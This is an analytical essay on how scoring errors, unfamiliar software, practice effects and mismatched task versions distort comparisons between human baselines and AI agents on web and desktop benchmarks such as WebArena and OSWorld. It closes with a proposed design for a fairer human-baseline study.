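Ambiguous instructions are a subtler problem. One WebArena task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. According to ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, which documents a revised version of WebArena, agents interpreted "full address" differently. One gave the street, town, county, state and postcode of Buffalo-Niagara airport. The revised task asks only for each airport's name, state and postcode.

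That agent's answer also left out Niagara Falls International Airport, which appears in ServiceNow's example of a correctly structured answer, so it would have failed even a lenient check. An oddly formatted answer can also have the wrong content, so a reviewer can't treat every formatting mismatch as a false negative.

### What reviewers found in recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks to find out how often such records are wrong. Of these, 93 came from AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of about 1,300 expert-reviewed web agent runs, and 57 came from a revised version of OSWorld in which XLANG had addressed more than 300 issues. The AgentRewardBench researchers had already found that rule-based scoring tends to under-report agents' success.

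Two language models labelled every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 runs, including all 74 where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause. In the final count, 16 of the 150 failures (10.7%) were runs that completed the task but were rejected by the validator. Another seven came from broken tasks, such as a web search that ended at a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots.

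False negatives were much more common on some benchmarks than on others. Dong and colleagues found them in five of 23 WebArena failures, three of 23 from VisualWebArena and none of 24 from WorkArena. In one of the WebArena runs, the agent had looked through the top ten posts in a books forum and correctly listed the five that recommended a single book. The OSWorld checkers wrongly rejected eight of 57 runs, mostly because they did not allow for valid alternative solutions.

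WorkArena's validators check specific records and fields in ServiceNow, which probably explains part of their better result. If they were as unreliable as WebArena's, all five false failures would come from WebArena only about 2% of the time. But 24 runs are too few to show that WorkArena's validators never reject correct work. Even if one in ten of the recorded failures were wrong, there would be an 8% chance of finding no false failures.

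These counts also depend on the reviewer. Of the 104 runs that everyone labelled, reviewers attributed between 7.7% (one model) and 20.2% (one of the human groups) to validator errors or broken tasks. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of false negatives the two models found fell from 24 to 14, counting each model's findings separately, so an audit that used only text logs would probably miss many false negatives.

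In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed every recorded failure by GPT-5.5 on a 165-task selection from WebArena. They tested the model with and without written guidance on how to do the tasks, and with limits of 15 and 25 steps. They changed a failure to a success only if the page, the site's data or the final answer showed that the agent had met the request. The agent's own statement that it had finished was not enough. They accepted harmless extra text, and a different order if the instruction didn't specify one.

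| GPT-5.5 setting | Original successes | Successes after review | Share of completed tasks that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guidance | 49 | 58 | 84% |
| 15 steps, guidance | 49 | 61 | 80% |
| 25 steps, no guidance | 43 | 57 | 75% |
| 25 steps, guidance | 51 | 63 | 81% |

The review raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 points and changed the comparison between settings. Without guidance, the agent originally appeared to do better with fewer steps, by 49 successes to 43. After review, the scores were 58 and 57, which means the validator had created most of the six-task lead. The agent attempted each task only once per setting, so neither difference is strong evidence about the effect of step limits.

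Gan and colleagues did not review recorded successes, so their corrections could only raise the scores, and any run that passed by mistake would still have counted as a success.

### The 11% in WebArena Verified

For *WebArena Verified*, a 2025 revision of the benchmark, developers audited all 812 tasks, repaired faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. Agents now return their answers in a fixed structure with labelled fields. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the validator converts dates, prices and similar values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. For tasks that change the site, it checks a record of the requests the browser sent to the server.

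The developers also stopped using a model as judge, which meant rewriting some tasks. In one example from ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, a task that asked for the main criticisms of a product now asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. The new version is much easier to mark, but it tests looking things up instead of summarising. The students' 78.24% on the original WebArena therefore can't serve as a human baseline for the revised tasks.

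The abstract of *WebArena Verified* reports that the revision reduced false negatives "by approximately 11%" for one baseline agent, without specifying whether this means percentage points or a proportion. If the original validator rejected 20% of completed tasks, which is about the average in Gan and colleagues' review, a fall of 11 points would leave 9%, while a proportional fall of 11% would leave almost 18%.

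The fall in false negatives seems more likely to be 11 percentage points than 11 percent, because an 11 percent fall would mean that an audit of every task had left about nine in ten false negatives in place. This is only a guess, and even if it is right, the 11 points could be a share of completed tasks or of all attempts.

### Corrections by competitors, and a stricter test

Surfer 2's developers corrected 71 WebArena tasks, almost 9% of the benchmark. Some corrections were trivial, such as changing "canlled" to "cancelled". Others affected scoring, such as fixing the order count or a web address that named the wrong sorting option. The agent scored 69.6% with the corrections and 67.4% without them, a difference of about 18 tasks, so most of the 71 corrections made no difference to its score.

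A company has an obvious interest in finding errors that lowered its own agent's score. Publishing both scores reduces this concern because readers can use the lower one. Earlier agents and the human participants did not benefit from the corrections, so 67.4% is also the fairer score to compare with theirs, though it still relies on model judges instead of the original text matching.

Stricter scoring can also lower a score. OpenAI reported that its browser agent Operator had a success rate of 87% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on live websites. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people audit each task, then built a revised set of 535. They named the website the agent had to use for each task, replaced outdated dates and wrote explicit criteria for success. Two researchers reviewed each task, with 95.9% agreement. Operator scored 68.6% on the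 revised set.

The fall of 18 points reflects changes to the tasks as well as scoring errors. Akkil and colleagues removed tasks that hardly required a web agent, such as finding the men's 100-metre world record, and added harder ones. They estimate that about 15% of the original tasks were of this kind. If Operator had solved all of those, dropping them would lower its score only from 87% to about 85%, but the harder replacements could have lowered it further. OpenAI had also excluded an unknown number of tasks and had not explained how it scored the rest.

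Changing an instruction can change what counts as correct, as the rule about websites shows. In the original benchmark, the agent had to find a vegetarian lasagne recipe and started on a recipe site, but it did not have to stay there, so a good recipe from elsewhere met the request. The revised instruction names the site, so a recipe from elsewhere now rightly counts as a failure.

Akkil and colleagues also criticise a common shortcut. The developers of another agent, Browser Use, had people review runs that an automatic evaluator marked "failure" or "unknown", but not those it marked "success". Like Gan and colleagues' review, this finds false negatives but misses false successes. That is reasonable when studying a validator's false negatives, but it biases an agent's overall score.

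### A share of failures or a share of completed work

The audits report two error rates that are easy to confuse. Dong and colleagues give the share of recorded failures that were actually successes. Correcting a score directly requires the share of completed tasks that the validator rejected. The relation between the two rates depends on how often the agent completes tasks.

Suppose 22% of recorded failures are wrong, as in the WebArena sample, and every recorded success is right. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, it also completed about nine of the 40 tasks recorded as failures, so the validator accepted 60 of 69 completed tasks, or 87%. If an agent passes 20 tasks, it also completed about 18 of the 80 recorded as failures, so the validator accepted 20 of 38, or 53%.

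Applying a weak agent's error rate to a strong agent, or agents' error rates to people, can therefore give badly wrong results. The share of completed tasks that pass can also vary for a single model on the same tasks, and ranged from 75% to 84% in Gan and colleagues' review.

### Why people failed

All of these audits examined agents' attempts. For people, the best evidence is the researchers' own accounts of why participants failed. Zhou and colleagues reported that half of the WebArena students' 37 failures were misread requests, incomplete answers or unfinished steps. In the other half, the students strayed further from the task.

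VisualWebArena's participants failed 26 of 230 tasks. Koh and colleagues describe most of the mistakes as minor, such as misreading the task or missing part of it. Some participants gave up on long searches after five or ten minutes, assuming the task was impossible.

| What the participant did | Most likely explanation | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a travel distance when asked for a time (WebArena) | Real error | Little, if the request clearly said "time" |
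| Gave a name when asked for a name and email address (WebArena) | Real error | Little, but an incomplete "full address" would be harder to judge |
| Filled in part of a product's details (WebArena) | Real error | The request might not have mentioned every field that the validator checked |
| Put an item in the shopping cart instead of the wish list (VisualWebArena) | Real error | Little |
| Gave up on a long search (VisualWebArena) | Real failure, but of patience more than ability | The item might have been missing from the site |

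Judging by the examples given, most of the failures in these groups look real. The general labels are less conclusive. "Misread the request" depends on the request having had one reasonable reading, and "incomplete answer" depends on the reference answer having required no more than the instruction did. A wrong reference answer could also make a correct student look careless, and someone reviewing the recording would notice only by counting the orders again.

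The WebArena students succeeded on 59 of 79 information-seeking tasks (74.7%) and 74 of 91 others (81.3%). Information-seeking tasks usually end in a typed answer, so errors in text matching might explain the lower success rate. This is weak evidence, because people also make mistakes when they count and copy things, and a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

Neither paper reports how many human failures were caused by validator errors, or how many came from each kind of slip. If the share of false failures was the same for the students as in the WebArena failures that Dong and colleagues reviewed, about eight of the students' 37 failures would become successes, and the human score would rise from 78% to 83%. If correcting faulty tasks helped the students as much as it helped Surfer 2, that alone would turn about four failures into successes. Both estimates use error rates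 from agents, which may not apply to people. Rescoring the recordings against corrected answers would be much more reliable.

This problem could have affected the WorkArena++ results less. The volunteers in that study failed six of 98 attempts, so validator mistakes could have lowered their success rate by at most about six percentage points.

### Correcting a score

If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Let *p* be the share of tasks that someone really completes, *s* the chance that completed work passes, and *f* the chance that uncompleted work passes. The recorded score has two parts, the completed tasks that pass and the uncompleted tasks that pass by mistake:

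> observed = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives:

> *p* = (observed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. Unlike the earlier equation for the measured gap, this formula allows for false successes as well as false failures.

Suppose *s* is 0.89, which would fit one reading of the 11% in *WebArena Verified*, and *f* is 0.02. If people score 78% and an agent scores 60%, then:

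> people: (0.78 − 0.02) / (0.89 − 0.02) = 87.4%
>
> agent: (0.60 − 0.02) / (0.89 − 0.02) = 66.7%

The correction widens the gap from 18 points to 20.7. When *s* and *f* are the same for both groups, it divides the gap by *s* − *f*, which is 0.87 here.

False successes also shrink the recorded gap, because the group that fails more often has more chances to benefit from them. Raising *f* to 0.10 in the example would widen the corrected gap to 22.8 points. According to ServiceNow, an agent that ran out of steps in the original WebArena could pass a navigation task if it happened to be on the right page. An agent that misunderstood a request for information could pass by reaching the page that held the answer. None of the reviews of failed runs measured *f*, because that requires checking recorded successes.

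The formula can also show that an assumed error rate is wrong. With *s* at 0.89 and *f* at 0.02, the WorkArena++ volunteers' 93.9% becomes an impossible 105.6%. Unless the volunteers were lucky, the validators in that study must have accepted more than 89% of their correct work.

### When *s* differs between people and agents

Using a single value of *s* assumes that the validator is equally likely to accept correct work from a person and from an agent. There are several reasons to doubt this.

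A scoring program can reject a correct answer because of its format. ServiceNow removed much of the ambiguity in WebArena by requiring answers in JSON, a standard data format that it notes modern models rarely have trouble producing. People do have trouble with it, and without help they could lose the point for a correct answer by leaving out a bracket. Cristescu and colleagues listed strict answer formats among the reasons for their participants' low scores on complex tasks. In ServiceNow's demonstration for human users, a short questionnaire produces the JSON for them.

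Agents can lose points in ways that people can't. To finish a task, an agent has to issue a final action in the correct syntax, while a person would type the answer and press a button. In one run that Gan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes, then issued several invalid final actions. It eventually stopped correctly, but the software still recorded an error.

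A model judge may also treat agents and students differently. Gan and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured their own output when judging. If the same happens with web tasks, a judge might accept an agent's phrasing more readily than a student's terse reply.

The WorkArena++ console could also give people a higher *s* than the agent, even if the validator applied the same rules to both, because a volunteer whose correct work did not pass could see that and try the task another way.

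Small differences in *s* have large effects. In the following table, the recorded scores stay at 78% and 60% and *f* stays at 0.02, while *s* is five points higher for one group and five points lower for the other.

| *s* for people | *s* for the agent | People, corrected | Agent, corrected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.89 | 87.4% | 66.7% | 20.7 points |
| 0.94 | 0.84 | 82.6% | 70.7% | 11.9 points |
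| 0.84 | 0.94 | 92.7% | 63.0% | 29.6 points |

The same recorded gap of 18 points could thus reflect a real human lead of 12 points, if the validator rejects the agent's correct work more often than people's, or of 30 points, if it rejects people's more often.

This uncertainty is larger than the sampling error that researchers usually report. With 170 attempts, a human score of 78% has a standard error of about 3 points, or 3.6 after the correction. The corrected score changes by 10 points depending on whether *s* for people is 0.84 or 0.94, and testing more people would not reduce that difference.

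## When these distortions change who comes out ahead

Most of the distortions measured or estimated so far change scores by between a few points and about 20. On WorkArena++ in 2024, people led agents by more than 90 points, so the distortions could change the size of the gap but not who was ahead. Many gaps reported in 2026 are under 20 points, and some are under five.

### How many successes the announcement would have to explain

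At L3, the WorkArena++ volunteers tested by Boisvert and colleagues succeeded on 46 of 49 attempts. Suppose that *k* of those successes happened only because the organisers had announced that a ticket must be saved. Without the announcement, the human score would have been:

> (46 − *k*) / 49

The table compares this score with GPT-4o's actual 0% and with two hypothetical stronger agents, neither of which gets the hint.

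| *k* | Human score | Lead over an agent at 0% | Lead over an agent at 80% | Lead over an agent at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 93.9 points | 13.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 2 | 89.8% | 89.8 points | 9.8 points | −0.2 points |
| 7 | 79.6% | 79.6 points | −0.4 points | −10.4 points |
| 15 | 63.3% | 63.3 points | −16.7 points | −26.7 points |

People stay ahead of GPT-4o unless all 46 successes depended on the announcement, which is implausible. But seven such successes would put an agent with an 80% success rate ahead, and two would put a 90% agent ahead. Nobody knows the value of *k*. Two seems quite likely, since several volunteers left a ticket unsaved. Seven is also possible, since it would take only about half of the 15 volunteers losing one attempt each.

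Sampling error makes the lead uncertain at even smaller values of *k*. With 46 successes in 49 attempts, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from 83% to 98%. This uses Wilson's method, which works better near 100% than adding and subtracting two standard errors. An agent's score of 90% falls inside that range even if the announcement made no difference. A score of 80% falls just below it, but if *k* is 2, the range starts at 78% and includes that score. The agent's score would also have sampling error.

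### A gap that doubles with the choice of attempt

Human and agent scores are close in BreakingWeb, a recent benchmark with normal and altered websites. The table compares the scores of its best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, with those of people on their cold attempts and immediate warm repeats.

| Sites | Agent | People, cold | Gap | People, warm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72.1% | 76.4% | 4.3 points | 80.7% | 8.6 points |
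| Altered | 44.5% | 66.4% | 21.9 points | 75.0% | 30.5 points |

Yin and colleagues compare this agent with the warm scores, which doubles the gap on normal sites. But the cold score more closely matches an agent's single attempt.

The tasks don't match either. The agent's score covers all 519 tasks, while people did 140 of them. The published tables allow a partial check because they break both scores down by what each complication mainly tests, such as patience or verification. Weighting the agent's score in each group by the number of tasks people did there leaves its overall score at 72.1% on normal sites and 44.5% on altered ones, so the mix of complications doesn't explain the gaps.

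The mix of websites and difficulty levels might still change who comes out ahead. The human set has equal numbers of tasks from each of the seven sites and each of the five difficulty levels, which the full benchmark may not have. This could matter a lot because agents passed 2% to 11% of the altered tasks on the imitation of Reddit, while strong ones passed 30% to 64% on some other sites. Yin and colleagues have released their data, so it would be best to rescore the agent on the 140 tasks that people did.

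If we treat every attempt as independent, the 95% interval for the cold gap on normal sites is about −4 to 12 points, so the agent could be ahead. The interval for the warm gap on those sites is about 1 to 16 points. On altered sites, the intervals are about 13 to 31 points for cold attempts and 22 to 39 for warm ones.

These intervals don't measure how much people differ. The four main annotators scored 60%, 74%, 83% and 89% on their cold attempts at normal sites. Three of them beat the agent and one did clearly worse, though they did not all have the same tasks. Replacing the best annotator with someone like the weakest would lower the human average to 69%, below the agent. On altered sites, the lowest scorer of the four got 60%, well above the agent's 44.5%.

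A small difference in scoring errors could also close the gap on normal sites. If the validator accepted every task people completed but only 94% of those the agent completed, and rejected all unfinished work, both would actually have completed about 76% of tasks. The benchmark therefore shows that people handled the altered sites better than this agent, but not who did better on the normal ones. A newer model that scored five points higher on the normal sites would pass the cold score.

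### Did GPT-5.4 pass people on OSWorld?

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The benchmark is a repaired version of OSWorld, whose tasks use Linux desktop programs such as a spreadsheet, an image editor and the Chrome browser. According to a footnote in the announcement, the human figure comes from the original OSWorld paper.

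*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took its human baseline from computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the programs before. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks, or about 72.36%. The median time was just under two minutes, but a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, expects that much of the time on these long tasks went into learning unfamiliar applications such as the image editor GIMP. To exceed the human baseline, GPT-5.4 therefore had to beat technically minded students who were new to the software. Someone who edits images for a living might do much better than they did.

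The students also took an earlier version of the test, so OpenAI compared a model's score on the repaired tasks with people's score on the unrepaired ones. The benchmark's developers announced the repairs in July 2025 in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), after working through more than 300 pieces of feedback over about two months. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the old scoring script had not allowed for both ways of treating the empty line between them. The developers reran many agents on the repaired tasks, but they mention no new human test and give human performance as "~72% from our original study". The benchmark's website, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, still shows 72.36%.

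It is hard to tell how much the tasks changed. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the scoring scripts and adjusted instructions only when absolutely necessary. But Epoch AI found that the update changed most of the instructions as well as the scripts, and that another 10% of the instructions have changed since.

GPT-5.4 led the students by 2.6 points, or about ten tasks. If the same scripts marked the students' work, and ten of their 102 failures came from faults that the developers later repaired, the lead would disappear. That would be a small share of failures for a benchmark with hundreds of reported problems. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 failed agent runs and found that OSWorld's validators had wrongly rejected eight of them, even after the repairs.

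The effect may be smaller for two reasons. Xie and colleagues fixed some faulty tasks while testing people, so the worst problems may already have been gone. Some tasks also depend on live websites, which may have become harder to use since 2024. A retest could therefore produce a lower human score, although a higher one seems more likely.

The repaired version still has serious errors in about 10% of its tasks, according to Epoch AI. One task asks for cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the validator also requires both times to be noon. Many other instructions are ambiguous. The two reviewers disagreed about whether a request to align a textbox was too unclear to be fair, and they found that people who knew the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to get stuck on such instructions. Familiarity with the work can therefore prevent some false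 failures, but the students had little of it.

Agents' scores are also sensitive to small changes. OpenAI had earlier reported 64.7% for another of its models, GPT-5.3-Codex. A new setting that preserved the screenshots' original resolution raised this to 74.0%. That 9.3-point increase is more than three times GPT-5.4's lead over people. The model had apparently been failing many tasks because its screenshots were not clear enough, a problem the students presumably did not have.

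The 95% interval for the students' score runs from 68% to 77%, which includes GPT-5.4's score of 75.0%. OpenAI's comparison of the two published numbers was correct, but it does not establish that GPT-5.4 was better at these tasks than people in general, or even than students new to the software.

### Newer agents, old baselines

Agents have improved since then, but the human scores they are compared with mostly have not been updated. For example, *OS-Omni* (November 2026) still quotes the 2024 figures of 72.36% for OSWorld and 88% for WebArena. The 88% comes from Xie and colleagues, who also tested people on a sample of 100 WebArena tasks. Zhou and colleagues had found 78.24% with their own students a year earlier.

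| Human baseline | Score | 95% interval | Recent agent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena++ L2, 49 attempts | 93.9% | 83% to 98% | 40.0% |
| WebArena, 170 tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | 78.2% | 71% to 84% | 73.6% |
| WebArena, 100 tasks (Xie and colleagues) | 88% | 80% to 93% | 73.6% |
| OSWorld, 369 tasks | 72.4% | 68% to 77% | 86.0% and 90.2% (repaired version) |

**WorkArena++.** The most recent published score appears to be 40.0%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro on 185 L2 tasks in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (April 2026). People would fall below that only if at least 27 of their 46 L2 successes were due to learning, hints or other advantages.

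The agent's score may be too low, however. Every model in the study failed all 57 tasks that involved reading a dashboard. In the original study, GPT-4o solved a few tasks that required reading charts when it received screenshots, but none when it received only text. The 2026 agents may have lacked the same visual information. But even if Gemini had solved every dashboard task, its score would have been only 71%, so people were ahead of this model, and no plausible distortion reverses that. Stronger models released since April might do much better. L3, where the announcement matters most, seems to have no recent score.

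**WebArena.** The two human baselines differ by about ten points, slightly more than sampling error would usually produce. Differences in participants, task selection and scoring could all have contributed. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists 73.6% for an agent called Qwen-UI-Agent on the original WebArena, after its developers corrected some of the reference answers and validators. People lead this agent by 4.6 points on the first baseline and 14.4 on the second, so the choice of baseline matters more here than most of the distortions.

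The smaller lead could easily be reversed. The agent's score lies within the interval for the students' 78.2%, and Zhou and colleagues' five students averaged 34 tasks each, which gave them plenty of time to learn the sites. But the agent benefited from corrections the students did not get, and correcting the students' false failures might raise their score to about 83%. Reversing the larger lead would take more, such as a learning gain of more than 14 points or several smaller distortions that all favoured people.

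On WebArena-Verified, the repaired version, OpenAI reported 67.3% for GPT-5.4, and *NorthCUA Technical Report* quotes 67.6% for another developer's model. The newest models may well score higher. But neither human score applies to the revised tasks, so there is no ranking of models against humans that the distortions could reverse.

**OSWorld.** By August 2026, agents were well ahead of the students. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists 86.0% for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and 90.2% for the leading agent. To match these scores, the students would have needed 51 and 66 more successes respectively, so at least half of their 102 failures would have to be false. The repairs and the remaining scoring errors are unlikely to account for that many, and sampling error is far too small to explain the gap. The best agents therefore probably now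 do better on these tasks than newcomers like the students.

Whether the agents do better than regular users is less clear. In Jang and colleagues' small study of web tasks, people who had watched a tutorial had a success rate about 14 points higher than people who had not. As a rough estimate, if familiarity with OSWorld's programs raised the human success rate by the same amount, people would score about 86%, level with Claude Fable 5 but still behind the leading agent. Correcting false failures would also raise the human score and, to some extent, the agents' scores.

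OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, could easily lead to a false comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on part of the new benchmark, almost exactly the students' score on the old one. But the new tasks are much longer, and the 72.6% includes partial credit for unfinished work. According to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it, on a version with modified tasks and grading. An agent from the company Simular scored 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without. Removing partial credit therefore lowers the scores by about 36 and 45 points, more than any distortion of the human baselines measured so far.

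## Designing a fairer human baseline

Correcting an old human score is hard when nobody recorded how people took the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, 28 did not report the number of participants, and just one stated a time limit.

Kang and colleagues note that some of these studies may have taken care that their papers don't describe. But the missing details can matter a great deal. People got 66.9% right when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% right on the same items when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models beat people in the first condition and six in the second. No web study rushes people like that, but even with no time limit, people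 scored 5.2 points higher when the question came before the picture instead of after it. That difference is larger than some of the current gaps between people and agents.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, offer three general principles for comparing people with algorithms. Researchers should plan around the known differences between the two, give both the same or closely matched trials, and follow the normal practice of psychology experiments. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle the details of every comparison. For web agents, most of those details concern familiarity, learning, misleading screens and scoring.

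### Before the study

The first decision is whose performance the score should represent. A team can define that group in a short phrase, such as "people who have used this product at least weekly for six months", and recruit people who fit it. This prevents a score for newcomers from being mistaken for a score for people who do the work.

Cowley and colleagues add that participants should not belong to the research team, because team members may have fixed ideas about how to do the task. Many web studies break this rule. VideoWebArena's participants were its authors, and the eight people who tested BreakingWeb were research collaborators.

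Recruiting people from outside the team costs money. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games that researchers tested on 486 members of the public. Each participant received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. A few seem to have misunderstood the bonus and skipped hard games to rush through as many easy ones as they could. The researchers reasonably excluded those sessions, but a team should write its exclusion rules in advance, because removing low scorers afterwards raises the human baseline while an agent's careless runs still count.

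Participants who meet the recruitment rule will still differ in how well they know the software. A short questionnaire and two or three unscored checks, such as finding a particular list filter, take about five minutes and let the team report results by level of familiarity. These checks don't measure a model's knowledge of the software. Researchers can ask the model the same questions, but good answers may only mean that the manual was in its training data.

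Some studies can avoid the problem by testing something new to everyone. Cowley and colleagues used computer-generated objects that nobody had seen before. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) came close to this with real software by comparing people and agents on 15 terminal programs from code repositories only a few months old. Users operate these programs by keyboard in a text window. This approach doesn't help a team that needs results for ServiceNow in particular.

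The next step is a pilot with people who will not take part in the main study. Its main purpose is to find misleading screens. If a screen misleads a share *q* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* pilot participants runs into the problem is:

> 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

A pilot with five participants has a 97% chance of including at least one person who is misled by a screen that misleads half of users. The chance falls to 83% for a screen that misleads three in ten and 41% for one that misleads one in ten. A pilot of this size would almost certainly have found the unsaved ticket problem in WorkArena++, but it would often miss rarer problems.

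Someone then has to watch the recordings. The ARC-AGI-3 researchers looked for levels where many people dropped out, replayed those sessions to see where players got stuck, and sent unclear games back to their developers. They also kept only games that at least two of ten people had completed. That filter suits a benchmark meant to be easy for people, but it would distort a survey of office work, because dropping every task that participants fail would make people appear able to do nearly everything. A team should repair or drop a task only if it finds a fault in the task, and a low score alone isn't enough to establish one.

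When the pilot reveals a misleading screen, the team can fix it or warn people and agents about it in the same words. Either approach removes false failures for both groups. A warning may be the only option for a commercial product, and it should go in the task instructions, where both groups will read it. Extra text can make an agent perform worse, as the tutorials did for GPT-4o in VideoWebArena, so the team should also do some agent runs without the warning.

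The team should then freeze the instructions, the site, the validators and the model version, and give the set a version number. XLANG Lab found that groups using the original OSWorld ended up running their own versions, and that some of them changed tasks to get higher scores. Live websites can't be frozen, so the best remedy is to test people and agents in the same week. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live data, and one of those tasks changed when speedtest.net removed a download feature.

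### During the study

Each session should start with one or two unscored practice tasks on an unrelated website. These take about ten minutes and teach people the testing software without teaching them the product. People will keep learning during the scored tasks, so the team should also counterbalance the task order and record each task's position in the session. The results must include these positions, because counterbalancing alone leaves the gain from practice in the human score.

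People and agents should also receive the same information about whether they have finished a task. In *Beyond Task Completion*, a person submitted a task by pressing a key combination three times, an agent submitted it by issuing a command, and the validator ran only afterward. Removing the live check that WorkArena++ gave its volunteers would probably lower human scores, because some people would stop too early, but agents are also judged on when they decide to stop. If the real product would tell an employee that a job is incomplete, the team should give that message to both people and agents.

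Equal limits for people and agents are hard to set. *VISTA* (2026) describes a game benchmark, GameWorld, that gave two people the same limit of 100 actions per task as the agents. On a website, though, an agent can fill in a field with one action, while a person needs a keystroke for every letter. For BreakingWeb, Yin and colleagues merged consecutive keystrokes in one field into a single step and combined rapid scrolls, but counted every retry and failed click. A team can count steps in pilot attempts this way, set a limit well above the longest successful attempt, and report how many people and agents reached the limit. Such counting rules don't make a minute of a person's time equivalent to a minute of a model's.

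Equal treatment also has to allow for the limits of human memory. Cowley and colleagues showed participants blurred reminder pictures to test learning rather than how much people could hold in mind. In a web study, a notes app would serve the same purpose, since the agent can usually reread its earlier steps.

Participants should be able to report problems after each task. The BreakingWeb form has boxes for a suspected bug, an ambiguous instruction and an unusual but valid method, and the lead annotator reviewed every report. Finding validator errors this way takes little effort, although people won't report an error they haven't noticed.

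If the organisers still have to make an announcement, they should record its exact wording and time so that they can separate the attempts before it from those after it. Comparing the two groups can mislead if everyone started together, as the WorkArena++ volunteers may have at their one-day event, because the later attempts also come from more practised people, and learning could explain any improvement. Spreading the sessions over several days helps, because people who start after the announcement get the warning before their first task. The agent should then attempt the tasks both with and without the warning.

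### After the study

Two reviewers should independently examine every recorded failure and a random sample of recorded successes, without knowing whether a person or an agent did the work. They need the instruction, the final pages, the submitted answer and a list of what changed on the server, presented in the same layout for every attempt. They should not see timings, mouse movements or a model's reasoning, which would reveal the source.

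Hiding whether a person or a model did the work keeps reviewers from being more generous to one side. The writing can still reveal the source, because polished text looks like a model's and misspellings look like a person's. Asking reviewers to guess the source shows how well the blinding worked. Reviewers also need a written rule for borderline cases, such as an unsaved ticket.

The sample of successes has to be fairly large, because if reviewers check 30 and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

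The team should publish both the strict score, which the validator recorded, and the adjudicated score after review. Readers who distrust the reviewers can use the strict score.

If the team corrects a validator after collecting the baseline, it can run the new version on the old attempts without testing anyone again, provided it saved the final state of every attempt. If the team changes an instruction, it needs new participants, at least for that task. The new participants should also do some unchanged tasks, because a higher score on those would suggest that the new group is more able than the old one.

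### A worked example with 16 people

Suppose a team wants to compare an agent with people who use an office product weekly. It recruits 16 such users and prepares 16 tasks in two sets of eight, A to H and I to P. Eight people do the first set in the orders below, which form a Williams design. The other eight follow the same pattern with tasks I to P. The team draws lots to assign tasks to letters and people to rows.

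| Person | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | H | C | G | D | F | E |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | H | E | G | F |
| 3 | C | D | B | E | A | F | H | G |
| 4 | D | E | C | F | B | G | A | H |
| 5 | E | F | D | G | C | H | B | A |
| 6 | F | G | E | H | D | A | C | B |
| 7 | G | H | F | A | E | B | D | C |
| 8 | H | A | G | B | F | C | E | D |

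Every task gets eight attempts, one at each position in the order people work through their tasks. The 16 people's first tasks therefore cover all 16 tasks once, so the scores on first and later tasks are based on the same set of tasks.

The agent does each task eight times with no memory of earlier runs. A second version of the agent keeps notes and works through the same 16 sessions as the people, with the tasks in the same orders. The team clears the agent's notes between sessions. In total, people make 128 attempts and agents make 256.

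If each task takes ten minutes and the introduction takes half an hour, each person's session lasts just under two hours. Paying participants at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 range would cost about $2,700 before bonuses. With a study this small, reviewers can check every attempt instead of a sample. If two reviewers each spend five minutes per attempt, the review takes 64 hours, about twice as long as the testing.

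The published table might look like this, with invented results:

| Group | Attempts | Strict score | 95% interval | Adjudicated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first task | 16 | 62.5% | 39% to 82% | 68.8% |
| People, fifth to eighth tasks | 64 | 87.5% | 77% to 94% | 89.1% |
| People, all tasks | 128 | 81.3% | 74% to 87% | 82.8% |
| Agent without memory | 128 | 75.0% | 67% to 82% | 73.4% |
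| Agent with notes, fifth to eighth tasks | 64 | 78.1% | 67% to 86% | 76.6% |

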